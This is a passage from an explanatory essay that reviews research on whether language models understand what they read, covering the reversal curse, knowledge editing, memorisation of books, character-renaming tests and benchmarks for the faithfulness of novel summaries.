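The same models can reverse a statement when it is in the prompt. When Berglund and colleagues included the statement after three worked examples, every size of GPT-3 scored 100% or close to it. Attention can use the name and the description together, whichever came first. This task was easy, since the model could copy the answer from the nearest statement. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) used a harder one, in which the prompt contained a whole set of training facts and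 the model had to find the relevant one. Gemini 2.5 Flash still reversed facts much better this way than after training on them.

### Teaching a model the other direction

An obvious remedy is to supply the missing order. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the words reversed but names kept intact. They argue that collecting more text won't solve the problem, because most facts are rare and may appear in only one order even across the whole internet.

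Another remedy is to change the type of model. Masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks using the words on both sides, escape the reversal curse at every scale tested, according to *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026). In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2026) attribute the curse to models' difficulty in binding concepts. They report a new design that overcomes it without reversed training data or attention in both directions.

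A model also has to learn when not to reverse a fact. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping the two halves of a sentence doesn't always produce a true statement. For example, "Merkel was a chancellor" doesn't mean that a given chancellor was Merkel.

If a remedy works, the model might have a single record of the fact that it can use in both directions, or it might have learned the reversed version as a second fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tried to find out which in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. They trained BERT-Large, an older model that predicts hidden words from the words on both sides, and Gemma 3, which first read a copy of each sentence with gaps in it. On the invented celebrities, BERT answered 86.4% of the reversed questions and Gemma 45.0%. When the researchers never hid the names, so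 that neither model practised predicting a name from a description, both scores fell to zero.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the activations just before each answer. The activations for a fact and its reverse stayed far apart. In Gemma, a linear probe couldn't distinguish the change in activations between a fact and its reverse from the change between two unrelated facts. The researchers conclude that the models probably store a fact and its reverse as separate entries.

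The researchers argue that the two directions of a single fact should be more closely linked than two unrelated facts, even if the states must differ because one leads to a name and the other to a description. However, their models were small, and this kind of probe could miss a more complicated link.

### Reversal in newer models

GPT-5, from 2025, reverses facts much better than GPT-4 did when asked about Tom Cruise's family, though the two models were tested on different questions. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. When GPT-5 answered without reasoning, it recalled 82.9% of its stored facts in the original order and 74% in reverse. Reasoning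 before answering cut the gap from about 9 percentage points to 2.

Reversed multiple-choice questions were no harder than the original ones, and nine of the 13 models did better on them. Calderon and colleagues infer that models learn the connection in both directions and have trouble only with recalling the answer. But a multiple-choice question puts the right name in the prompt, so a model can retrieve facts about that person and check them against the question, which requires only the original direction.

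Reasoning may help in the same way. Chaudhry and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason at length about facts it had recently learned. On questions that could be answered only by reversing a fact, it still couldn't go straight from the description to the name. It did better than chance by proposing names and checking each one, but much worse than when the facts were in the prompt. A model could find the American president born in Hope, Arkansas, this way because there are only a few dozen candidates, but the method would work less well for a regional minister.

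GPT-5's high score also doesn't show that it reverses the facts it reads, because other websites may state many of the same Wikipedia facts in the opposite order.

### Outdated leaders

A model can't have learned the results of elections that took place after its training ended. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) tests this with a prompt that lists three successive American presidents and the years they took office, then gives the next year and leaves the name blank. The 3-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 got all five elections before its cutoff right but answered "R." for 2024. GPT-2 completed the entry for the 2020 election with "George W.", the start of a name that was already in the prompt.

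Most questions about leaders don't include a year. The answer to "Who is the president of Brazil?" depends on when someone asks, and the training text contains answers from many years. If a model's training text ended in mid-2023, it would include four years of articles about President Bolsonaro and about six months of articles about his successor, Lula, so the model would need to give more weight to the later articles. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tests this with 18 facts that change over time, including who most recently became president of Brazil.

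A model's knowledge cutoff isn't always clear. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the developer's stated cutoff, the model's answer when asked for it, and estimates based on the model's knowledge of events. For Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's date was January 2025, the model's answer was April 2024, and the benchmark's estimates were February 2023 and December 2024.

An outdated answer is weak evidence against understanding, because a person cut off from the news would make the same mistake. A more informative test is how the model answers questions about related facts after an update.

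### Editing in a new president

Retraining a large model after every election would be expensive, so researchers have developed methods for changing one fact at a time. ROME, which came out of the 2022 work on causal tracing, changes a table of weights *W* in one of the model's MLP layers:

new W = W + u × vᵀ

The list *v* makes the change take effect mainly when the model processes a particular subject, such as "the United States", and *u* pushes the output toward the new answer. A question that never mentions the United States, such as "What office does Donald Trump hold?", may not trigger the change. Berglund and colleagues note that such edits work in only one direction.

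*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) uses the example of changing the American president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The First Lady should change too, the president's party should become Republican, and the previous president should now be Biden. The country's capital and currency should stay the same.

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) measured how often such consequences follow. They edited 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects, covering 54 kinds of relation. They counted only edits that had worked, and only related questions that the model could answer before the edit. The table illustrates four of their tests with a president, but the scores are averages over all kinds of fact, for GPT-2 and three editing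 methods.

| What the test checks | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that follow logically | The previous president is now Biden | 27–39% |
| Facts about the new president | The president's party and spouse | 17–38% |
| Questions that reach the country indirectly | The president of the country where the Golden Gate Bridge stands | 14–39% |
| Facts that should stay the same | The capital and the currency | 34–39% |

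The models did much better when a question used another name for the same subject, such as "America" for the United States. Their accuracy on these questions was at least 86.8% in every setting.

Edits to facts about well-known subjects were less likely to have the right consequences. When the researchers used ROME on GPT-J, a larger model, 53.8% of logical consequences followed for random subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because popular subjects have more related facts to update. If so, facts about the president of a large country would be especially difficult to edit.

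Methods from 2025 have the same trouble. *SUIT* (2025) introduces one of them and reports results for 100 edits to popular subjects. The method got 26% of the logical consequences right and about 50% of the facts about the new person or thing. It and the two rival methods scored zero on questions that reached the edited subject indirectly. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that accuracy generally falls as a question needs more steps.

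Some newer methods supply the consequences separately. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses rules such as "a person's mother is the father's spouse". If an edit gives Alice a new father, Carol, the program queries the model for Carol's spouse and edits in that person as Alice's mother. A similar rule could update the First Lady. The model can supply the fact when queried, but the original edit didn't lead the model to use it.

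*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) uses made-up news articles, including one in which Grace Chihana becomes president of Malawi. During training, the model learns the target answer without the article in its input. The aim is for the model to reason with the new fact as it would if the article were in the prompt.

Failed edits are limited evidence about the original model, because editing can damage it. In Cohen and colleagues' tests, the edited models gave wrong answers about most facts that should have stayed the same. If a model stored each fact separately, changing one should have left the others intact. In 200 failures after researchers edited Llama with ROME, the model gave the old answer in only 20.5%, said something like "unknown" in 45%, and gave a wrong or irrelevant answer in the rest. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors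 in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) extends the search for damage to facts with no known connection to the update.

Changing a model's activations can affect more of its answers than changing a fact in its weights. Anthropic's swap of France for China changed several answers because it changed which country the model was working with. ROME changes one fact about a country, and the model may still reach the old answer in other ways.

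### When a news article contradicts the weights

Many chat services now search the web and add what they find to the prompt. Suppose that a model learned in 2024 that Lazarus Chakwera was president of Malawi, and that the prompt now contains the article about Grace Chihana. In a simplified picture, the article raises the score for "Chihana" and the weights raise the score for "Chakwera". By the formula that turns scores into probabilities,

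P(Chihana) ÷ P(Chakwera) = exp(score of Chihana − score of Chakwera)

so if Chihana's score is 2 points higher, the model is about seven times as likely to write her name.

Cohen and colleagues also tried the prompt method, leaving the weights alone and putting the new fact at the start of the prompt after the words "Imagine that". This worked better than any of the editing methods. On popular subjects, GPT-3 correctly answered 86.1% of questions about the new person or thing and 65.6% of those that reached the edited subject indirectly. It also kept 83.8% of the facts that should have stayed the same. But it got only 31% of the logical consequences right, largely because it often declined to answer.

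In a sample of Llama's failures with this method, the model gave the old answer in only 11% of cases and avoided answering in 71%. The words "Imagine that" probably helped, because they instructed the model to accept the statement whether or not it was true. A real article comes without that instruction and may be false or out of date, so a model that keeps the answer it learned in training isn't always making a mistake.

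Questions with several steps are harder because the model can revert to the old fact at any step. For example, it could correctly name Chihana and then describe Chakwera's party. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026), whose subtitle reports that models fail at this kind of reasoning, uses a second model to locate such errors. The second model reads the first one's written reasoning and checks whether it states, contradicts or leaves out each fact it needs, such as the name of the current British prime minister. This can distinguish a model that never took up the new fact from one that stated it and then reasoned badly.

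### Separate facts, or one way in?

A supporter of the pattern-matching view can point out that the model's facts don't behave like connected knowledge. It can learn who Daphne Barrington is and still be no more likely than chance to name her from her description. Even after remedies that work, the model seems to store the link from name to description separately from the link from description to name. Calderon and colleagues instead favour the reading that the model has the knowledge but can't always retrieve it.

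The second reading needs a qualification for the invented people. If the model had a weak link from the description to the name, the right name should have become at least slightly more likely, and it didn't. So there was apparently no link in that direction that a better prompt could have used. The model did learn something about these people, though, since it could answer reworded questions that kept the original order. The representation view is consistent with these results if a name leads to a state that stands for the person and a description often doesn't, but not if every fact in the model automatically works in both directions.

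Human memory is directional too. People recite the alphabet more slowly backwards than forwards, and Berglund and colleagues cite several studies in which backward recall was harder. In one of these, from 1995, changing the visual and spatial features of the study material affected backward recall but not forward recall, which suggests the two may use different mechanisms. Calderon and colleagues compare a model's failures to having a name on the tip of one's tongue, and its success at multiple choice to recognising an answer one couldn't recall.

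The comparison with people is limited. Remembering a sequence backwards isn't the same as reversing a fact about a person, and Berglund and colleagues cite no experiment on people reversing such facts. They say they know of no human ordering effect as extreme as the one in their models. People also usually have the whole sentence in mind when they learn a fact, so they can notice both directions at once. In that respect they are more like a model with the sentence in its prompt than a model in training.

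Training text probably states facts about leaders as famous as Merkel many times in both directions, from name to description and from description to name. A deputy minister whom newspapers always name before describing is a better test. A model might describe her career accurately when given her name but fail to name her when given a description of that career.

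## Summarising a famous book the model was trained on

To summarise *Pride and Prejudice*, a model has to choose the main events, put them in order and keep track of who did what. It may have the novel's text in its weights, since Austen's books are free online. Its training text almost certainly also included many accounts of the novel, such as encyclopedia articles, study guides, reviews and school essays. From all this material, it may have built a representation of the plot and characters that links Elizabeth Bennet to her sisters, to Mr Darcy and to her changing opinion of him.

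A good summary doesn't show how the model produced it. The model could write "Elizabeth turns down Darcy's first proposal" by condensing the chapter, paraphrasing a study guide or working from a representation of the two characters. A pupil who has read only the study guide could write the same sentence.

### Summaries from memory

In *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) asked six models for detailed plot summaries of well-known books without giving them the text. The same models then compared each summary with the one on SparkNotes, a study-guide website, and scored it from 1 to 10. Most books averaged between 6 and 7, where 6 means that a summary has most of the major plot points but misses key details or characters. *Pride and Prejudice* had the highest average, at 7.46.

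The models' summaries matched SparkNotes on about half of the individual words but on far fewer pairs of neighbouring words, so the models weren't reciting it. They could still have been paraphrasing it, or reciting some other guide. Coronado-Blázquez notes that for books this famous, the training text would contain summaries even if it didn't contain the book.

*Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) compares summaries written from memory with summaries written from the full text, using 25 classics and two models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote five summaries of every book from its title and author, and five from the full text, when it was told not to use anything it already knew. The two models then compared 25 pairs of summaries per book, each with one from memory and one from the text, and judged which was more complete. A book's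 score could range from −25, if the summary from the text was always judged more complete, to 25, if the one from memory always was.

For most books, summaries written from the full text scored higher than those written from memory, often by more than 20 points. But summaries of *The Count of Monte Cristo* from memory scored above 20 with some combinations of writer and judge, and summaries of *Ulysses* also tended to be rated better when written from memory. Fu and colleagues suggest that the models lose track of the middle of a very long text, a problem they avoid when working from memory. Gemini's summaries of *The Divine Comedy* were also rated better from memory, partly because some of those it wrote from the full text were incomplete.

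The judges saw only the two summaries, not the book, so an invented event could have made a summary look more complete. The researchers read some of the unusual cases and generally agreed with the judges. However, the comparison can't fully separate reading from remembering. A model with Dumas's novel in its prompt still has what it learned about the novel in training, and telling it to ignore this may not work.

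The same problem occurs with film scripts. In *End-to-End Long Document Summarization using Gradient Caching* (2025), GPT-4o's summaries shared more word sequences with the reference summaries when it was given only the film's title and year (a score of 41.85) than when it was given the whole script (38.94). A high score on such a test may therefore mean that the model has seen similar summaries before.

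### How much of a book is in the weights

Researchers can measure directly whether a model has memorised a book's text. The most detailed attempt is by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They took passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 and calculated how likely it was to continue with exactly the next 50:

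P(continuation) = P(token 1) × P(token 2) × … × P(token 50)

Each factor is the probability of the right token given everything before it. A single run over the passage gives all 50 probabilities, so the researchers don't have to generate any text.

The product falls quickly unless every factor is close to 1. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, the product is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, so the model would reproduce the passage word for word in about three attempts out of five. At 0.90 per token, the product is about 0.005, or one attempt in 200. Even a probability of 0.90 for every word of a novel would be remarkable, since a sentence can usually continue in many reasonable ways.

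Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.001, which corresponds to an average of about 0.87 per token. They started a new passage every ten characters, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They then calculated how much of each book was memorised:

coverage = characters inside at least one memorised continuation ÷ all characters in the book

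The researchers tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download, including several versions of Meta's Llama, on 200 books. All came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that developers had used to train some of these models. The researchers picked half of the 200 at random and chose the rest themselves, including popular and obscure titles.

The table shows coverage for the first Harry Potter novel and for *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous fantasy novel, at three stricter thresholds. All three models had trained on Books3.

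| Model | Book | Probability at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

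Llama 3.1 70B had also memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*, but only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3. For most of the 200 books, its coverage was below 2%. Coverage also differed between models of similar size. For Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, it was about 49% in Llama 3.1 70B, 6% in Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% in DeepSeek V1 67B. So some models memorise some books, but most combinations of model and book in this study showed little memorisation.

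To check that they weren't counting lucky guesses, the researchers ran the same test on novels published in 2025, after the Llama models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came near the threshold. The test is more likely to miss memorised text than to count lucky guesses. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50 tokens of lead-in to nearly 80% with 800.

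A model can also memorise parts of a book it never trained on. Microsoft's Phi 4 did not train on whole copyrighted books, but it could reproduce a few passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, all widely copied quotations, including one from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Similarly, the seven largest models in the study had all memorised the same two passages of *Beloved*, both containing lines that many websites quote.

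Researchers have looked for memorised books in commercial models too, but they disagree about how to measure memorisation. A description of a scene often shares exact phrases with the book, so if the prompt contains one, some matching words in the output may come from the prompt and not from the model's weights. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), a critique of one recent measurement, discusses how researchers try to remove these matches.

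### Guessing a missing name

An earlier test needs no access to a model's probabilities. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) took short passages that contain one character's name and no other names, hid the name and asked the model to supply it. One example is "The door opened, and [name], dressed and hatted, entered with a cup of tea." The answer is Gerty, but nothing in the sentence points to her. One of the researchers tried the test without looking anything up and got every answer wrong. Always guessing "Mary", the most common name, would be right 0.6% of the time.

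The researchers tested 571 works of English-language fiction, with 100 passages from each. GPT-4 got 98% right for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% for the first Harry Potter book and 62% for *Pride and Prejudice*. It averaged 24% for novels published before 1923 and almost as much for science fiction and fantasy, but only 3% for books nominated for the Pulitzer Prize and 2% for English-language fiction from outside Britain and the United States.

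A book's popularity online explains much of this pattern. Chang and colleagues searched the web for exact ten-word phrases from each book and compared the number of results with GPT-4's score. The rank correlation with Google's results was 0.74 for books published before 1928 and 0.37 for later books, which are mostly still in copyright. Many of the matches for copyrighted books came from reviews, pages of quotations and study guides, so the model may have been trained mainly on excerpts from these novels. The researchers suspect that a book's general popularity raises both the number of search results and GPT-4's score, since a widely read book has more copies, quotations and discussion.

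A model can pass the test without remembering the passage word for word. If it recognises *Alice* from a caterpillar or a tea party, it can guess "Alice", and it will often be right because she is in nearly every scene. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play in stories, still uses missing names as one of five checks that a model doesn't already know a story. It traced some apparent successes to names that were easy to guess, and replaced one story whose names any model could guess. *OWL* (2025) extends the test to translations and audio recordings, where the model can't rely only on memory of the English page.

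Familiarity with a book also helps a model answer other questions, but some more than others. When Chang and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the year in which a 250-word passage first appeared, it was off by an average of 0.6 years for the tenth of books it knew best and 14.5 years for the tenth it knew least. It could have recognised the novel and recalled its date. They also asked how much time passes within a passage, which a model has to work out from the passage itself. GPT-4's guesses correlated better with the correct answers for the best-known tenth than for the least-known tenth (0.50 against 0.27), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. For the best- and least-known fifths, the correlations were almost the same, at 0.47 and 0.46.

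### Can a model memorise a book and understand it?

A person can both memorise a text and understand it. An actor who knows all of Hamlet's lines may understand the play better than most of the audience. There is no obvious reason why models should be different. A model that has memorised *1984* could also have a representation of Winston Smith that it uses to answer questions about him.

Memorising a novel's text isn't enough to summarise it. Cooper and colleagues' method shows that a model can continue a passage when given the preceding lines, but a person who asks for a summary supplies only the title. The model would have to find the important scenes and condense them, and no paragraph in *1984* summarises the whole plot. Study guides do contain such paragraphs, so if the model is only matching patterns, it is more likely to be drawing on memorised summaries than on the memorised novel.

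Memorisation makes a correct answer weaker evidence of understanding. Researchers can address this by altering the book so that a memorised answer no longer fits, or by asking a question whose answer isn't stated in any book or summary.

### Changing the characters' names

In earlier experiments on leaders, models often relied on a person's name to retrieve information about them. Renaming the characters in a scene prevents a model from using the original names this way, but a reader who follows the scene should do about as well as before.

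Jiang and Ferraro (2024), in *Beyond Math*, tried this on six tests about stories. In one, GPT-4o had to say which character spoke each line of dialogue from a television show. It was right 78.2% of the time with the original names but only 32.0% after the researchers replaced them with names from another culture, such as Jie Zhang for Sheldon. Two other models lost about 30 percentage points. Three people also answered questions in both versions, and their accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points, so the new names didn't make the questions much harder for a human reader.

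The effect was usually smaller when the questions were about the personalities of characters in novels:

| Model | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 44% | 40% |

Most of GPT-4o's and DeepSeek V3's performance on novels evidently didn't depend on recognising the names. Jiang and Ferraro suggest that the kind of question matters, since guessing a speaker depends on linking particular lines to a particular name, while judging someone's personality requires inferences about motives. A fan of the show would also guess speakers from memory, so the large drop in that test shows that the models relied on memory. It doesn't show that they were unable to use another method, though they did poorly when they had to.

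Newer models still depend on names to some extent. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (October 2026) tests whether models notice insincere politeness. The researchers made two new versions of 508 multiple-choice questions about 170 scenes, changing the names but keeping the characters' ranks, relationships and dialogue. Four models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, scored between 3.5 and 9.7 percentage points lower on average on the renamed versions. A model the researchers had trained for the task scored no lower overall. Training therefore seems able to reduce this reliance on names, at least for this task.

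Detective stories suit this kind of test because the solution is a name that a model may have memorised. *WHODUNIT* (2025) swaps all the characters' names, or replaces them with names from Harry Potter, and then asks models to identify the culprit. A model that only recalls the culprit's name from the original novel will give the wrong answer. The Harry Potter names could also mislead a model into choosing a character just because he is now called Voldemort.

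### Changing what happens

Renaming the characters doesn't change the plot, so a model that recognises it can still use a stored summary. Changing the plot is a stricter test. A researcher could rewrite the end of *Pride and Prejudice* so that Elizabeth refuses Darcy a second time and goes to live with her aunt and uncle in London. If a model's summary of this version has her marry him, the model has answered from memory. If it includes the refusal but attributes it to something that happens only in the original ending, it has mixed the two versions.

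The closest experiments tested isolated facts instead of novels, and models usually followed the text they were given. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models, in 96% of cases, accepted a fluent, coherent passage that contradicted what they had learned. They accepted passages less often when the contradiction came from crudely swapping one name for another. Another 2024 study found that even an irrelevant passage can interfere with recall, which happened in more than 60% of cases across six models. For example, a model that can normally name the director of *The Dark Knight* might fail to after reading a paragraph about medieval poetry.

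Based on this evidence, a model asked directly how the novel ends would probably accept a well-written new ending. It is less certain whether a summary of the whole book would reflect the change, because the new ending would be a small part of a long text, and Fu and colleagues' results for *The Count of Monte Cristo* suggest that models don't always use long texts well.

A model that can follow an unfamiliar text may still reason about it less well than about familiar material. *MemoReason* (2026) tests this by pairing factual documents with fictitious versions that have the same structure and questions. Models did worse on the fictitious versions. Since the questions require the same steps in both, the models' stored knowledge had probably been helping them with the factual ones.

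### Questions that no summary answers

The other approach is to keep the book unchanged and ask a new question about it. For *PRELUDE*, Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025) had two language models invent episodes from the earlier lives of 40 characters in 13 novels. People who had read the novels several times then marked whether each episode was consistent with the book. This produced 795 questions with answers that the models couldn't have memorised, because the episodes were new.

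In one invented episode, Abbé Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, goes to India as a young Jesuit, studies an ancient medical text and becomes an expert on poisons. No single sentence of the novel contradicts this, but the annotators rejected it because Faria never shows such expertise and doesn't speak Hindi. They accepted another episode, in which he deciphers an alchemist's manuscript at university, because it suits his character. In 88% of cases, the answer depended on evidence from more than one part of the book.

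The researchers compared models with people on 100 of these questions. In the main test, the models had to rely on what they had learned in training, without access to the novels. The researchers also read some of the explanations to check whether correct answers had valid reasons.

| Who answered | Correct answers | Correct answers with valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 68.7% | 43% |
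| DeepSeek-R1, from memory | 65.0% | 47% |
| OpenAI's Deep Research, searching the web | 63% | 51% |
| People familiar with the novels | 82% | 79% |

The figures for valid reasoning come from each model's best run, while the other scores for Gemini and DeepSeek are averages over three runs. Each question has only two possible answers, so a model that guessed would be right about half the time, and a score of 69% could include many lucky guesses. The check on reasoning is therefore more informative, and it showed that the models had a good reason for their answer a little less than half the time.

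Giving the models relevant excerpts from the novels didn't reliably help. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell to 63.3%, and models given excerpts often rejected an episode over a minor or debatable inconsistency. The excerpts totalled about 20,000 tokens per question, so they may have omitted evidence that a person with the whole book could find. The web search did no better, which supports the claim that existing commentary doesn't contain the answers.

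Neither view fits this result well. Models that had only stored text and surface cues shouldn't have been able to give valid reasons for their verdicts on so many new episodes. Some episodes are easy to reject on tone alone, such as one in which a general in a realistic historical novel learns magic, but that can't explain all the valid answers. Yet a model with a full representation of Faria should have come closer to the human score. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models of 2025 lacked true comprehension, which seems too strong for systems that reasoned correctly about 45% of the time. The people also had an advantage because they could go back to the books, while the models worked from memory or excerpts.

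## Summarising a book the model has never seen

A novel that came out last week can't be in a model's training text. If someone pastes it into the prompt and asks for a summary, the model can't recite the book or paraphrase a study guide, as it might with *Pride and Prejudice*. It has to get every detail specific to the story from the prompt, which often exceeds 100,000 tokens for a full-length novel. A new novel therefore tests whether the model can transfer what it has learned to an unfamiliar story. If it only matches patterns, we would expect copied sentences and stock plots, whereas if it represents what it reads, we would expect it to form new representations of the characters' states.

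To summarise a murder mystery by Benjamin Stevenson, set on a train, the model has to work out that "Ernest", "the narrator" and "he" are the same man. It also has to keep what a character believes apart from what is true. For example, a publisher called Wyatt apologises to Ernest for a bad review because he wrongly thinks that Henry McTavish, one of his authors, wrote it. The model must also connect some events to their effects hundreds of pages later, and choose the few dozen events, out of the thousands in a novel, that belong in a summary.

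### How a model ties Ann to the pie

To follow even a simple story, a model has to attach each property to the right character. Researchers call this binding. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied it with short texts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" The pairings are arbitrary, so the model can't have learned the answer in training.

They found that models use three mechanisms to retrieve "Ann". The positional mechanism finds that the pie is in the second clause and retrieves the person from that clause. The lexical mechanism uses the word "pie" in the question to find the person paired with it, wherever the clause is in the list. The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer directly to the word "Ann". The model reads "Ann" before "pie", so its activations at "Ann" can't contain anything about the pie. To answer "Who loves pie?", it needs something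 at "pie" that points back to "Ann".

To tell the mechanisms apart, the researchers transplanted states between two prompts. The original prompt was "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", with the question "What does Tim love?" The other prompt was "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", with the question "What does Ann love?" They took the state at the end of the second prompt, just before the model retrieves its answer, and put it in the same place in the original. The new answer depends on what the state contains:

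| If the state contains | The model answers |
|---|---|
| The position of the clause (second) | Jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | Ale |
| A pointer to the answer (pie) | Pie |

An answer of "pie" could also mean that the state already held the finished answer. To test this, the researchers changed Ann's food in the second prompt to cod, which the original prompt never mentions. After the transplant, the model didn't answer "cod", but it did when they transplanted the state from one layer later. So the earlier state held a pointer, which couldn't retrieve "cod" from a text that didn't contain it.

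With 20 clauses in the list, the positional mechanism was reliable only near the beginning and the end. In the middle, it accounted for about 20% of the answers from Gemma 2 2B, a small model, and many of the other answers came from a neighbouring clause. The lexical mechanism mostly compensated when the answer came last in its clause, and the reflexive mechanism mostly compensated when it came first.

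Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three in a formula for the score of each candidate answer:

score = positional term + lexical term + reflexive term

The positional term is a bell curve around the correct clause, narrow at the ends of the list and wide in the middle. The other two terms each add a fixed amount to a single candidate. The formula's probabilities scored 0.95 for agreement with Gemma's, where 1 means identical. The positional term alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every candidate the same probability.

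The 95% agreement comes from one model on one task, and it measures how well the formula predicts the model's output, including its mistakes. The study's evidence for the wider pattern is broader, covering nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights and ten tasks, although only two models did all ten tasks and the other seven did two.

These results favour the representation view, because the answers depend on states that the model has just formed from the prompt, linking a particular person to a particular food. But these links are fragile. When the researchers put filler sentences between the clauses, up to about 10,000 tokens in all, the lexical mechanism weakened and the position of most clauses in the first half of the list became almost unreadable. A novel is more than ten times as long. Its other sentences also matter to the story, and its characters change, whereas each person in the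 test loves the same food throughout.

### Checking summaries claim by claim

In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) ran the first large human check of whether summaries of whole novels are accurate. To avoid paying people to read long books, they recruited 14 people who had already read, for pleasure, novels published in 2023 or 2024. Five models summarised 26 of these books. GPT-4 then split the summaries into 3,158 claims, and the readers marked each one for accuracy, usually quoting the book as evidence. Checking five summaries of one novel took a reader about 11 hours.

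The models summarised each book in pieces and then merged the summaries. The size of the pieces differed greatly:

| Model | Tokens read at once | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 6.7% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 12.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% |
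| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 17.2% | 11.5% |

The readers couldn't verify the remaining claims. Even with 91% of claims faithful, a typical Claude summary of 23 claims contained about two that the book didn't fully support. Only five of the 130 summaries were faithful throughout.

GPT-4 read only a few pages at a time and did about as well as GPT-4 Turbo, which could read most of a novel at once. The comparison isn't clean, since the models differ, but it shows that a summary can be largely faithful even if the model never read the whole book at once. Condensing a few pages accurately is enough to produce many true statements, so a high faithfulness score is weak evidence that a model represents the story as a whole.

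In their general comments, the readers complained of missing information in 52% of Claude's summaries and in 65% to 85% of the other models'. Depending on the model, between a third and two thirds of the summaries left out key events. Events were in the wrong order in a third of Claude's summaries and in over 60% of Mixtral's. At least a fifth of Claude's summaries focused on the ending at the expense of the beginning.

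Kim and colleagues also sorted 205 of the unfaithful claims by type. About 39% misdescribed the state of a character or relationship, and about 32% misreported an event. Half of the 205 could be refuted only by indirect reasoning, because no sentence in the book directly contradicted them.

### True and false versions of the same claim

A faithfulness check covers only what a model's summary includes, so it can miss parts of the book that the model left out because it didn't follow them. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) chose the questions themselves in *One Thousand and One Pairs*. Their test, NoCha, contains 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books, 63 of which were published in 2023 or 2024. People who had read the books wrote each pair, which consists of a true claim and a false one that differs from it in a single respect. The model received the entire book and one claim at a time.

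One example on the NoCha website comes from *The Tainted Cup*, a fantasy mystery. In the true claim, a character called Nusis can't work out what kind of portal a certain key opens, despite her skills, while in the false claim she can. Choosing correctly requires recognising that the "key" is really the cure for a poison and doesn't open any portal.

A model gets credit only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly. If it is right about 80% of individual claims and its errors are independent, its score is

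0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

or 64% of pairs. Guessing gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. A model that calls everything false would be right about half of the claims but none of the pairs.

GPT-4o had the highest score, 55.8%. Claude 3 Opus scored 49.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 48.1%, while the other three commercial models scored between 34% and 41%. All the open models did worse than guessing, which is possible because many of them often gave the same verdict on both claims. Other readers of some of the books agreed with the official answer on 148 of 152 single claims (97.4%), which under the same assumption corresponds to about 95% of pairs.

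The errors weren't quite independent. GPT-4o was right about 77.5% of the true claims and 75.9% of the false ones, so independence predicts

0.775 × 0.759 = 0.588

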